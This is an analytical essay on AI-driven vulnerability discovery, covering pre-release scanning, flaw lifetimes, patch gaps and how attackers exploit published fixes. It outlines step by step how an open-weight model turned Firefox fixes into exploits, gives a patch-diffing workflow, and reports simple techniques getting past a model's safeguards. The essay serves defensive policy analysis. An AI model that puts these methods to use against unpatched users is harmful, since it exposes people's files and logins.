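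OpenAI's commit scanner, launched as Aardvark in October 2025 and later renamed Codex Security, checks each new commit against the rest of the project and a description of the threats the project faces. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside projects over 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is roughly one critical or high-severity finding per hundred commits, which seems manageable for most development teams.

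These were the tool's findings, though, and owners may not have confirmed or fixed them all. The total may also include old flaws, because Aardvark searched a project's existing history when an owner first connected it. To measure the head start, OpenAI would need to report how many real flaws its customers removed from new commits before shipping the code.

### A contest that asked what one change had broken

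The AI Cyber Challenge came closer to testing this directly. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, but the systems also found some that were already in the code. At the 2024 event, Team Atlanta's system found a crash bug in SQLite, which led Google Project Zero to try Big Sleep on the same program.

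The final, in August 2025, included full scans, in which a system had to search an entire program, and delta scans, in which it had to find a flaw that a set of recent changes had introduced. For the photo viewer, a delta scan would supply the old program and the new caption code. The system would have to notice the missing length check, create a photo that triggered the error and write a fix that kept captions working. An owner would want a scanner to do much the same before accepting the change.

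Together, the seven finalists found 54 different planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That is cheap compared with an expert's time, but it would add up for a project that ran a full search on each of its thousands of commits.

The totals combine both types of task, so they don't show what share of the flaws in new changes was caught. They also count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, while an owner might use only one. Every planted flaw had to be provable with a test input, which excluded many mistakes in a program's own rules, such as the one that exposed the private album. Still, the contest showed that automatic systems could connect a recent change to a security flaw and often fix the flaw, well before the models that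 Mozilla used in 2026 became available.

### Flaws that never appear in the count

An owner who catches a flaw before release usually has nothing to announce. If the photo viewer's developer adds the missing length check during code review, no customer installs the vulnerable version and nobody needs a CVE number. People might later find the discussion if the project is open source and its reviews are public, but in a closed product perhaps only the developer and one or two colleagues will ever know about the flaw.

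Even flaws that do reach users can be hard to count. Vendors don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover themselves, as Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, and some browser makers don't. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under just three CVE numbers. Somebody comparing the release with another program by CVE count would have missed almost all of Mozilla's work. (The 316 include bugs that Mozilla found by other means, which is why the number is higher than 271.)

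Mozilla has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory error it finds. Part of a sharp rise in Firefox's CVE count could therefore come from the new counting method rather than from additional flaws.

Public counts thus tend to make clean-ups of old code look impressive while leaving out flaws caught in new code before release. That omission doesn't show that scanning before release works well, since the flaws it misses can also go uncounted until somebody finds them. Owners could settle much of this by publishing how many confirmed flaws they remove before release and how many they later find in code that passed the same scan. Facebook partly did this for Zoncolan by reporting flaws stopped during review separately from those found in the existing codebase.

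## Old bugs in shipped code versus new bugs in unreleased code

Scanning code before release can't help with flaws that are already on users' computers, such as the Firefox bugs that went unnoticed for 15 and 20 years. How much it reduces overall risk depends on how long flaws usually survive and how quickly new ones replace those that owners fix.

### How long flaws survive

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 published vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. They started from each fix, looked up when developers had last changed the lines in and around it, and took a weighted average of those dates. For the photo viewer's missing length check, they would look up the age of the copying code next to it. A single estimate can be wrong by years, but the errors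 largely cancel out in a big sample. For 1,171 flaws whose origin people had traced, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. Half lasted more than 1,078 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Nearly all these flaws therefore lasted longer than a pre-release window like Firefox's 19 to 33 days. The study counts only flaws with CVE numbers, and flaws caught before release often never get one, so these figures don't measure how well pre-release checks work.

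*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives a more direct answer for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. The study covered 15 versions, starting in 1998. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. Even a perfect scan of all code added after that version would have prevented only the other 38%. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported, although the developers had done an extensive security audit not long before the study period began.

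### New code is riskier, but there is more old code

Google's figures for Android suggest that new code matters more than old code. Google (2021) found that about half of Android's memory errors were less than a year old. Google (2024) estimated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code.

That estimate assumes that flaws decay like radioactive atoms, with the same share of the survivors disappearing each year. If the average flaw lasts L years, code that is t years old has

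e^(t/L)

times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the average of 4.1 years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, the result for five-year-old code is about 3.4. With an average of 2.5 years, which Google uses for its own projects, it is about 7.4.

Old code can still contain most of the flaws, because there is usually much more of it. Suppose the photo viewer has 900,000 lines of five-year-old code and 100,000 lines of new code, and the new code has 100 flaws. The old code would then have between 122 and 265 flaws, or 55% to 73% of the total. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, which largely explains why so many of its flaws were old.

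A recent bug may also have been in shipped code for months. An eight-month-old bug is recent by Google's measure, but in a browser with a two-week release cycle it would already have been in more than a dozen stable releases.

Android's recent history is close to a test of what happens when an owner stops adding flaws but leaves most old code alone. Around 2019, its developers began to write more of their new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and then to below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, so their share didn't shrink only because other flaws increased. Google was also making its older code safer, which may explain part of the improvement.

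A perfect scan of new code should have a similar effect. If the viewer's owner never shipped another flaw, this is how many of the existing ones would remain, assuming the same steady decay:

| Years after the last new flaw | Average lifetime of 4.1 years | Average lifetime of 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 61% | 45% |
| 5 | 30% | 14% |
| 10 | 9% | 2% |

Halving the number of flaws would take roughly two to three years. This estimate relies on flaw lifetimes from a period when people and older tools did the searching, so AI searches of the old code could shorten that time considerably.

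### The quiet months after a release

Attackers need time to learn a program, which gives its owner a little longer to find bugs the scan missed. Clark, Frei and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010). The median release went 110 days before anyone disclosed an exploitable vulnerability in it, a period the researchers call the honeymoon.

In 62% of releases, the honeymoon (the time from release to the first vulnerability's discovery) was longer than the gap between the first vulnerability and the second. This is surprising because attackers should find the easiest flaws first and take longer to find each later one. Clark and colleagues conclude that in this early period, attackers' familiarity with a program matters more than the quality of its code. Attackers may learn reusable techniques from the first discovery, or it may draw other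 attackers to a program that now looks weak.

The study also found that 77% of these first vulnerabilities affected earlier versions too, so a scan of only the new code would probably have missed them. The figure was 83% for open-source programs and 59% for closed ones. Open-source projects released new versions more often, so each release may have contained less new code, which would raise their figure. In about a fifth of cases, somebody had disclosed the flaw before the new version came out, so the owner could have caught it by checking the release against a list of known flaws.

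AI might shorten the honeymoon, since a model can read a large program far faster than a person can. The study's data end in January 2008, so they can't show whether this has happened, but they give a reason to doubt it. Open-source programs had a slightly longer median honeymoon than closed-source ones (115 days against 98), even though attackers could read their source code. Access to the code evidently wasn't enough if nobody was looking closely. But AI makes it easy to look, and an attacker who can scan every new release doesn't need to wait for someone else's discovery to show which programs are worth examining.

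Browsers now release a new version every two weeks, so about eight versions ship in 110 days. Most versions would be replaced before their honeymoon ended, but attackers would grow steadily more familiar with any flaw that carried over.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for signs that flaws run out as people report them, but found no clear decline in the rate of reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. On the most favourable reading of the data, half of a program's flaws would be gone after 2.5 to 3.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

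If flaws don't run out, Rescorla argued, finding them in released software may do more harm than good, because a published fix tells attackers about a flaw they might never have noticed. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, C_private is the cost of secret attacks before the flaw becomes public, and C_public is the cost of attacks afterwards. If C_public is 10 and C_private is 5, disclosure is worthwhile only if p is above two-thirds.

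Before release, nobody is running the flawed version, so a fix gives attackers nothing to exploit and the right-hand side is zero. Apart from the cost of the search and repair, removing the flaw is worthwhile if there is any chance an attacker would have found it. Rescorla's argument therefore supports scanning early. AI also weakens the argument for leaving old flaws alone, because p rises when many people can find the same bug with the same model.

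Ozment and Schechter found signs that the flaws in OpenBSD's original code were running out. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of their study to 28 in the second, and their model estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the total. They dated flaws from the code's history, which is more reliable than the database Rescorla used. But they couldn't measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes might therefore mean fewer flaws to fix, or just fewer people working on them.

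In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code. Yet in 2026, AI found hundreds more flaws in Firefox, some dating from before 2011.

These results are compatible if each search method has its own limited set of flaws it can find. People and fuzzers may have been running out of flaws they could find in Firefox when AI made it possible to find many more. Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and expected a "substantial backlog" of such bugs in other widely used software. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Linux's USB code. A researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities there in 2017 and another in 2019,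 and a different fuzzing method then found more in versions that developers had already fuzzed extensively.

If Holley is right that owners will soon be able to find every flaw, each new model should eventually find fewer old flaws than the model before. That hadn't clearly happened by late October 2026, when Firefox 159 came out with 167 security fixes, though some of the fixes may have been for new flaws.

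### When AI writes more of the code

Developers keep adding flaws while owners work through the old ones, and AI lets developers write code faster. If the viewer's developers used AI to write three times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, a scan before release would have to remove two-thirds of the new flaws to keep the number that ship from rising. With ten times as much code, it would have to remove 90%. If AI also doubled the number of flaws per line, the scan would have to remove 83% with three times as much code.

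The owner in the earlier example removed 80 of 100 flaws. A scan that effective would make up for a fivefold increase in code, but much of its benefit would go towards cancelling out the extra flaws.

The choice of programming language may make a bigger difference than the scan. By November 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. Vander Stoep estimates the rate at 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single flaw, and people have had less time to find flaws in that code. But the gap is large enough that an owner who used AI to write ten times as much code, all in Rust, would probably still add fewer memory errors than they did with C and C++. Rust wouldn't prevent mistakes in the viewer's own rules, such as the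 one that exposed the private album.

The Android flaw was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading image files, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator had put off-limits areas around blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silently damaging other data. This made the flaw easier to notice and, on devices with that allocator, impossible to exploit. An owner can catch a flaw before release without AI and can limit the damage from one it misses.

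### Next year's model and this year's release

A version that passes this year's scan will still be on users' computers when a better model comes out. Suppose the viewer's owner ships one release a year, and each release adds 100 flaws. This year's model can find 80 of those 100, next year's can find 90, and the following year's can find 95. Each model can find everything the previous one could.

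| Year | New flaws removed before release | Flaws in earlier releases that only the latest model can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | None yet |
| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 95 | 10 |

Scanning before release gets better every year, but each new model also exposes ten flaws in software already in use. In year 3, five of the ten come from each of the two earlier releases. The owner has no head start on these flaws if attackers get the model on the same day, and fixing them after release takes more work because the fix has to reach every user.

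A bigger jump in model ability would expose more flaws at once. Mozilla found more flaws when it moved from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although Mozilla's search system had also improved. An attacker with a similar system could switch to a new model just as easily.

Early access to a model can give owners a second head start. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, so Mozilla could use it on Firefox before most attackers had a comparable model. This helps only owners who get access and can deliver their fixes before attackers get an equally good model.

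Owners also need to rescan the versions people use, because the newest code may no longer contain the flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux memory error that a developer introduced in 2015. About a year later, a code cleanup removed it, but nobody labelled it a security problem. Because stable versions receive only critical fixes, their users could have remained exposed. Six months later, a new feature brought the error back, and developers fixed it within a month.

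Many developers are reluctant to touch old code. Clark and colleagues quote the makers of Coverity, a static analysis tool, as saying that when it found more than 1,000 bugs, customers typically recorded them, fixed only new ones, and avoided changing code they hadn't touched in years, in case they broke something. That policy was easier to defend when an expert needed months to find an old flaw.

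## Open-source projects: public code and fixes visible before release

Open-source developers usually publish a fix for old code before users can install it. They also publish new features early, often weeks before a release. Attackers can use both, but publishing a fix early is more dangerous because the old flaw is already on users' computers, while a flaw in a new feature endangers almost nobody until it ships.

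### Reading new code before it ships

Suppose the photo viewer is open source, the caption code enters the public repository on March 1, and the new version ships on April 1. An attacker who scans every commit might find the missing length check on the first day, build an attack during March and use it on release day. If the viewer were closed source, the attacker couldn't start until April 1.

If an attacker needs s days to get from the code to a working attack, and the code is public for w days before release, early publication gives the attacker an extra

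min(s, w)

days in which to attack users. The median honeymoon in Clark and colleagues' study was 110 days. Taking that as a rough value for s, and Firefox's window of 19 to 33 days for w, early publication would expose users for an extra 19 to 33 days. If AI cuts s to two days, the cost falls to two days. So as AI gets faster at finding flaws, attackers gain less from seeing new code early, because a scan on release day would be almost as good. (Source code is also easier to search than a binary, but attackers keep that advantage for as long as the code stays public.)

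The attacker gains nothing if the project fixes the flaw before April 1. A project that scans each change can therefore keep most of the benefit of acting early, even though attackers can run the same scan.

A fix to unreleased code can still lead attackers to similar flaws in code that has already shipped. A careful developer would check the older code for those flaws before publishing the fix.

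### How outsiders recognise a silent fix

When an open-source project fixes a flaw that has already shipped, its developers often publish a silent fix, a change whose description doesn't mention security. They hope attackers will overlook it among hundreds of routine changes.

*How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011), by Adam Barth, Saung Li and colleagues, showed how poorly Mozilla concealed security fixes in Firefox's public code. Firefox's developers linked each change to a bug report, and Mozilla restricted access to reports about security, so an outsider could follow the links and take a refusal as a sign that the change fixed a vulnerability. That was enough to identify security fixes immediately on 260 of 300 days of Firefox 3's development.

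Mozilla responded by making the descriptions less informative. Barth and colleagues then used machine learning to rank changes by other details, such as who wrote them. An attacker who examined up to two changes a day could have added five months of exposure over an eight-month period. The researchers doubted that hiding more details would help, and argued that projects should keep security fixes secret until they are ready to release them.

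Frank Li and Vern Paxson found the same problem beyond Firefox in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which covers more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Attackers who watched the repositories could often start work on an exploit weeks or months before anyone announced the vulnerability.

Researchers later taught language models to recognise silent fixes from the code itself. *Finding A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), by Jiayuan Zhou and colleagues, used a model that looked only at the changed lines. A project can leave out the link to the bug report and write a bland description, but it can't publish a fix without the changed lines. The photo viewer's developer could call the change "tidy up caption handling", but the new line would still compare the caption's length with the space available. Burying that line in a large reorganisation might hide it better,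 but it would also give human reviewers more to check and could introduce new flaws.

These tools only flagged changes that deserved a closer look. Few people had the skill to then work out the flaw and build an attack. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed this obstacle. Its researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them without help.

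An attacker may not need to see the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the open-source maintainer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found a way to exploit a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the patch was public. Madhavapeddy concluded that a rumour is enough. This is one maintainer's experience, and a maintainer may recognise a useful hint more easily than an outsider would. But open-source projects often discuss a coming fix with other projects that share the code, so a rumour has many chances to start. In August, according to Cornelißen, somebody scanned a security fix only ten minutes after a maintainer of the programming language OCaml proposed it in public.

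### Attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's result didn't mean that ordinary attackers could do the same. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether they could, using GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks it as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work, roughly equal to the best closed models of half a year earlier.

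Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, say they wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. Each test went like this:

1. The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out.
2. They told it to look for fixes in Firefox's public code that the stable version didn't yet contain.
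3. The model picked out the changes that mattered for security, although Mozilla had described them as ordinary improvements.
4. It chose which flaws to use, built an attack, tested it in an offline environment and revised it when it failed.
5. It succeeded if it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

The researchers gave no further help after the second step, and the model had up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, calls these "one-click exploits" because the visitor only had to open the page. A real attacker could have stolen saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

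Updating promptly wouldn't have protected users, because the attacks worked on the newest version they could install. Mozilla released the six versions over about 40 days, so each was current for nearly a week. If an attacker had started work on each release day, taken 12 to 48 hours, and been able to use the attack until the next release, fully updated users would have been exposed for roughly 70% to 90% of those 40 days.

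GLM 5.3 usually needed more than the published fix. In one attempt, it worked out a memory error from a fix and used it to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked its access to the file, so it had to add several more stages. Against the most recent versions, it relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. It is unknown whether the same method works on Firefox 159, though Epoch AI expects it to be substantially harder.

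The experiment is therefore strong evidence that silent fixes no longer stay hidden, but weaker evidence that a fix alone is enough for an attack. Some of the attacks, as the model built them, would have failed without the unpublished flaw. The repeated rediscovery is also worrying, because if one model finds the same unpublished flaw every time, other people who use that model can probably find it too.

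Success against every release may seem hard to square with Anthropic's 8 attacks from 18 patches. But Epoch AI's model could choose its targets. If each patch had an 8-in-18 chance of yielding an attack, independently of the others, an attacker who tried five would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Firefox releases now contain far more than five security fixes. (The comparison is loose, because reading a file from the visitor's computer is harder than running code inside the browser, and GLM 5.3 is the weaker model.)

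The $1,000 figure covers only the computing for each successful attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including the offline environment and early experiments. A criminal would have to repeat some of that work but could then reuse it. At $1,000 per release and one release a week, keeping up with Firefox would cost about $52,000 a year, which many criminal groups could afford.

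No company that provided access to GLM 5.3 blocked the work. The researchers presented it as a security exercise, but say that otherwise nobody could have told them apart from real attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, similarly found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Because people can run GLM 5.3 on their own computers, a provider's monitoring wouldn't stop a determined attacker anyway.

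Similar attempts on Chrome failed, even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failures are still some evidence that Chrome was harder for this model. Google's fast patching may leave fewer fixes visible before release, or Chrome's sandbox may have been harder to escape. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

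### Stronger models find flaws that weaker ones can then use

In open-source projects, publishing a fix weakens the advantage that PentesterLab says owners get from having better models than attackers. A frontier model may find a flaw that GLM 5.3 could not find, but once the owner publishes the fix, GLM 5.3 only has to analyze a few changed lines. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has already seen signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found.

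AI audits of old code also give attackers more fixes to study. Since February, Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov. Any fix that became public early gave attackers a chance to exploit the flaw before users received the update.

Like Rescorla's argument about published fixes, this is a reason to catch flaws before release, not to leave old ones alone. If the viewer's developer had caught the missing check before the caption feature shipped, they could have published the fix immediately without endangering anyone on the stable version.

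Attackers do act before fixes are released. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, leaked before they were patched. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the investment firm a16z, say that attempts to exploit the flaws reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix. The leak may not have come from a public commit, so the case is better evidence of attackers' speed than of the danger of silent fixes.

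### Releasing fixes faster

An owner can respond by shortening the patch gap. Suppose fixes enter the public code at random times and ship in the next release. If releases are T days apart and an attacker needs a days to build an attack, the average fix leaves users exposed for

(T − a)² / 2T

days, as long as a is no more than T. A fix published just before a release gives the attacker no time, while one published just after the previous release gives the attacker nearly the whole interval. With Epoch AI's fastest attempt and its time limit as the values of a, the formula gives these results:

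| Time between releases | Average exposure if an attack takes 12 hours | Average exposure if an attack takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13.5 days | 12.1 days |
| 2 weeks | 6.5 days | 5.1 days |
| 1 week | 3.0 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 day | 3 hours | None |

Firefox moved down this table in 2026. *Firefox is doubling its update pace* (Sood, 2026) reported in July that users would no longer wait a month for the next version, and the faster cycle began in September. Mozilla now also ships smaller updates between the main versions, so users get an update about once a week, as they do with Chrome. Mozilla director Sylvestre Ledru had asked people to treat the faster schedule as an experiment, according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026).

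The formula assumes that a fix can go into the next scheduled release, but browsers need several days of testing first, as Bobby Holley points out in Mozilla's account of its plans. If a project with weekly releases publishes each fix and then tests it for three days, average exposure to an attack that takes two days to develop rises from 1.8 days to 4.5. With daily releases, the average would still be about 1.5 days. Once releases are frequent, a project can gain more by testing faster, or in private, than by releasing more often.

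Faster release cycles also leave less time to scan new features, but a project can partly avoid this conflict by releasing fixes quickly and new features later. Mozilla can do this with Firefox's small weekly updates, which can include an urgent fix without the newest features.

Browsers are an unusually easy case because they update themselves on hundreds of millions of computers. Epoch AI was more worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. Such products often include open-source components, and their vendors must adapt and test a fix before shipping it. If the component's own project releases faster, those vendors' users may benefit little.

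### Keeping fixes out of public view

In 2011, Barth and colleagues advised keeping fixes secret until release, and Ament and colleagues recommend the same. The developer would write and test the missing length check in a private copy of the viewer's code, then publish the source and the update together. The old flaw would stay on users' computers for just as long, but outsiders would have no fix to study before the update.

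Keeping a fix private until release is hard for a project that relies on the public for testing. Firefox's Nightly and Beta users find problems that automatic tests miss, but sending them a private fix also gives attackers a binary to compare with the previous one. A volunteer project may lack private test machines or enough trusted reviewers who know the code. The project also has to decide who else gets the fix early. A company that builds its own product on the project's code needs the fix before attackers see it, but every extra recipient could leak it.

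Antipov reports that Mozilla has gone back to keeping the regression tests for its fixes private until the update ships. Developers normally publish such a test with each fix, to check that later changes don't bring the flaw back. For the viewer, the test might be a photo with a 5,000-character caption, which is most of what an attacker needs to know. Withholding the tests has little downside, but it may only slow attackers down, because GLM 5.3 built attacks from changed code with no official description of the flaw.

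Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences at different times, because attackers usually have to chain flaws from more than one layer. Suppose Mozilla published fixes for the process that displays web pages only in odd weeks and fixes for the sandbox only in even weeks, and shipped each batch at the end of its week. An attacker could learn about flaws in one layer from the public code but would have to find flaws in the other layer independently.

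GLM 5.3 found a missing piece on its own, so this schedule by itself wouldn't have stopped its attacks on the most recent versions. The schedule will work better as Mozilla removes the flaws that available models can find without a hint. It would give less protection to users who are two updates behind, because both kinds of fix would be public before they had installed either. Some fixes would also have to wait their turn, though Mozilla says it doesn't want to slow repairs down. Mozilla has given no date for the change.

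A reader of Schneier's post lists private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching among Madhavapeddy's proposals. In virtual patching, a network service filters out attacks before they reach the vulnerable program. This could protect the viewer's website by rejecting photos with over-long captions while the developer tests a real fix. It would do much less for someone who opens a photo from a memory stick. The filter may also have to go to many operators, so attackers could learn about the flaw from the filter instead of the fix.

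### Closing the source

Cal.com went much further when it closed its main code in April, although it kept an open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) gives security as the only reason.

Closing the source should work better for Cal.com than for a browser. Cal.com runs its scheduling service on its own servers, so customers of that service don't receive a binary that attackers can reverse-engineer. A browser maker that closed its source would still have to send old and new binaries to everyone. Ament and colleagues expect AI to get better at reading binaries, and a reader commenting on FOSS Force (2026) predicts that all software will soon be open source for practical purposes.

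The decision also changed less than the announcement suggests. It's FOSS points out that Cal.com's production code already differed from the public version, with major rewrites of how it logs users in and handles their data. Attackers reading the public code were therefore already studying a somewhat different program. This makes the old public copies less dangerous to Cal.com, but it also gave the company less to gain by hiding the rest.

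It's FOSS also objects that Cal.com treats AI purely as a tool for attackers. One of Pumfleet's own examples shows AI helping defenders. He cites a 27-year-old flaw that AI uncovered, and It's FOSS notes that Mythos Preview found it in the open-source operating system OpenBSD, whose developers have since patched it.

In July, three months after the announcement, OSV's *CVE-2026-16624* (2026) listed a serious flaw in Cal.com's open-source edition. The program let users set up notifications for a team without checking that they belonged to it, so any logged-in user could collect another team's booking data. This is the same kind of mistake as the exposed private album. Attackers could have found the flaw in the public source, as Cal.com feared, but listing it publicly also gave people who run the open edition a chance to learn that they needed a fix. If Cal.com's closed service once had the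 same flaw, the public might never know.

### Open code also attracts defenders

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". But most projects had few people looking for security flaws, so mistakes in widely used programs lasted for decades. AI makes Raymond's claim more plausible, because a company with a good model can search software it doesn't own without hiring a team of experts.

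Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all searched open-source code for flaws. When Anthropic's researchers reported their first Firefox bug to Mozilla, they included a proposed patch that Claude had written and they had checked. The owner of a closed product would have to search for flaws itself or give outsiders access to its code. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but they don't break that total down into open and closed programs.

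This help goes mainly to famous projects. An AI company gains publicity from finding flaws in Firefox or Linux, but not from finding them in a small library that two volunteers maintain, even if thousands of products include it. Attackers have more reason to search the small library because nobody else is searching it. Its volunteers can now run GLM 5.3 themselves, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too. But the volunteers would have the same model as the attackers, and probably less money and time to run it.

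Projects that do attract help have to check what they receive. *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr.ca, 2026) reports a May 2026 conversation with Cal.com's chief executive in which the author predicted that code review might soon become the bottleneck, because AI can find bugs and write fixes faster than people can read them. The author proposed using AI for the review too. That may work for simple repairs, such as adding a missing length check, but a change to who can open a private album still needs somebody who knows what the project intended.

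Open-source projects also gain more from outside defenders when they deliver fixes quickly. If outsiders report 50 old flaws in the viewer and its developers publish and ship the repairs within a day, attackers have little time to exploit the flaws. If the repairs are public for a month before the next release, attackers have that month to study them and try to exploit the flaws in the version people still use.

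## When the fix comes after release: update comparison, exploit speed and slow patching

The vendor of a closed-source product can keep the source code of a fix private, but it has to send the repaired program to its users, some of whom may be attackers. Those attackers can compare the new version with the old one and work out what changed.

### Comparing two versions of a program

Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. For the photo viewer, it would go roughly like this:

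1. The attacker keeps a copy of last month's viewer and downloads the update.
2. A comparison tool splits both binaries into functions and pairs up the ones that look alike.
3. The tool sets aside the pairs that match, which leaves a short list of functions that changed.
4. In the function that copies captions, the attacker sees that the new version compares two numbers before it copies anything. The old version doesn't.
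5. The attacker guesses that the old version mishandles long captions and tests the guess on a copy of it.

The update narrows the attacker's search from the whole binary to a few functions. A large update takes longer to sort through but gives the attacker more flaws to choose from.

David Brumley and colleagues were the first to automate turning a patch into an exploit, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their system compared a program before and after a patch and looked for a check that the patch had added. It then calculated an input that the new check would reject, since that input would probably trigger the flaw in the old version. The system worked on patches from Windows Update for five Microsoft programs, although some of the exploits only caused a crash. The method depended on the patch adding a check, so it would have struggled with a fix that reorganised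 the code instead.

Brumley and colleagues also warned that releasing an update in stages gives the first recipients a chance to attack everyone still waiting for it. Most Firefox users get a release two days after the first group, which is about as long as Epoch AI's model had for building each attack.

By comparing releases, attackers can find only flaws that were in at least one of them. Suppose version 5 of the viewer is the first to have captions. If the developer adds the length check before releasing version 5, attackers may notice the check, but no release has the caption code without it, so there is nothing to exploit. If the developer adds it in version 6 instead, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the two versions, and everyone still running version 5 is exposed.

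A scan before release doesn't always avoid this problem. If the owner scans the whole program before releasing version 9 and finds a mistake that dates from version 5, the fix in version 9 exposes users of versions 5 to 8. This may happen often, since most of the first vulnerabilities in Clark and colleagues' study also affected earlier versions.

### How soon attacks begin

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, estimates that the average time to exploit a vulnerability was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

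The average can be negative even if attackers exploited most flaws after the patch. If they exploited four flaws ten days after the patch and a fifth 75 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a fuller picture. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, counted the vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in each period. It measured the delay from the publication of the flaw's CVE entry, which is often close to the date of the fix:

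| Delay from publication to first known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (attacked on or before that day) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80. The second row is the most relevant to patch diffing, because these attackers are the most likely to have learned about the flaw from its fix. That row has nearly as many flaws for half of 2026 as for all of 2025.

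The first row shows no clear trend. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the share for 2024 as 23.6%, so it rose in 2025 and then fell back. Faster patching couldn't have prevented the first attacks on these flaws, but removing the flaws before release would have, if the owner's scan could have found them.

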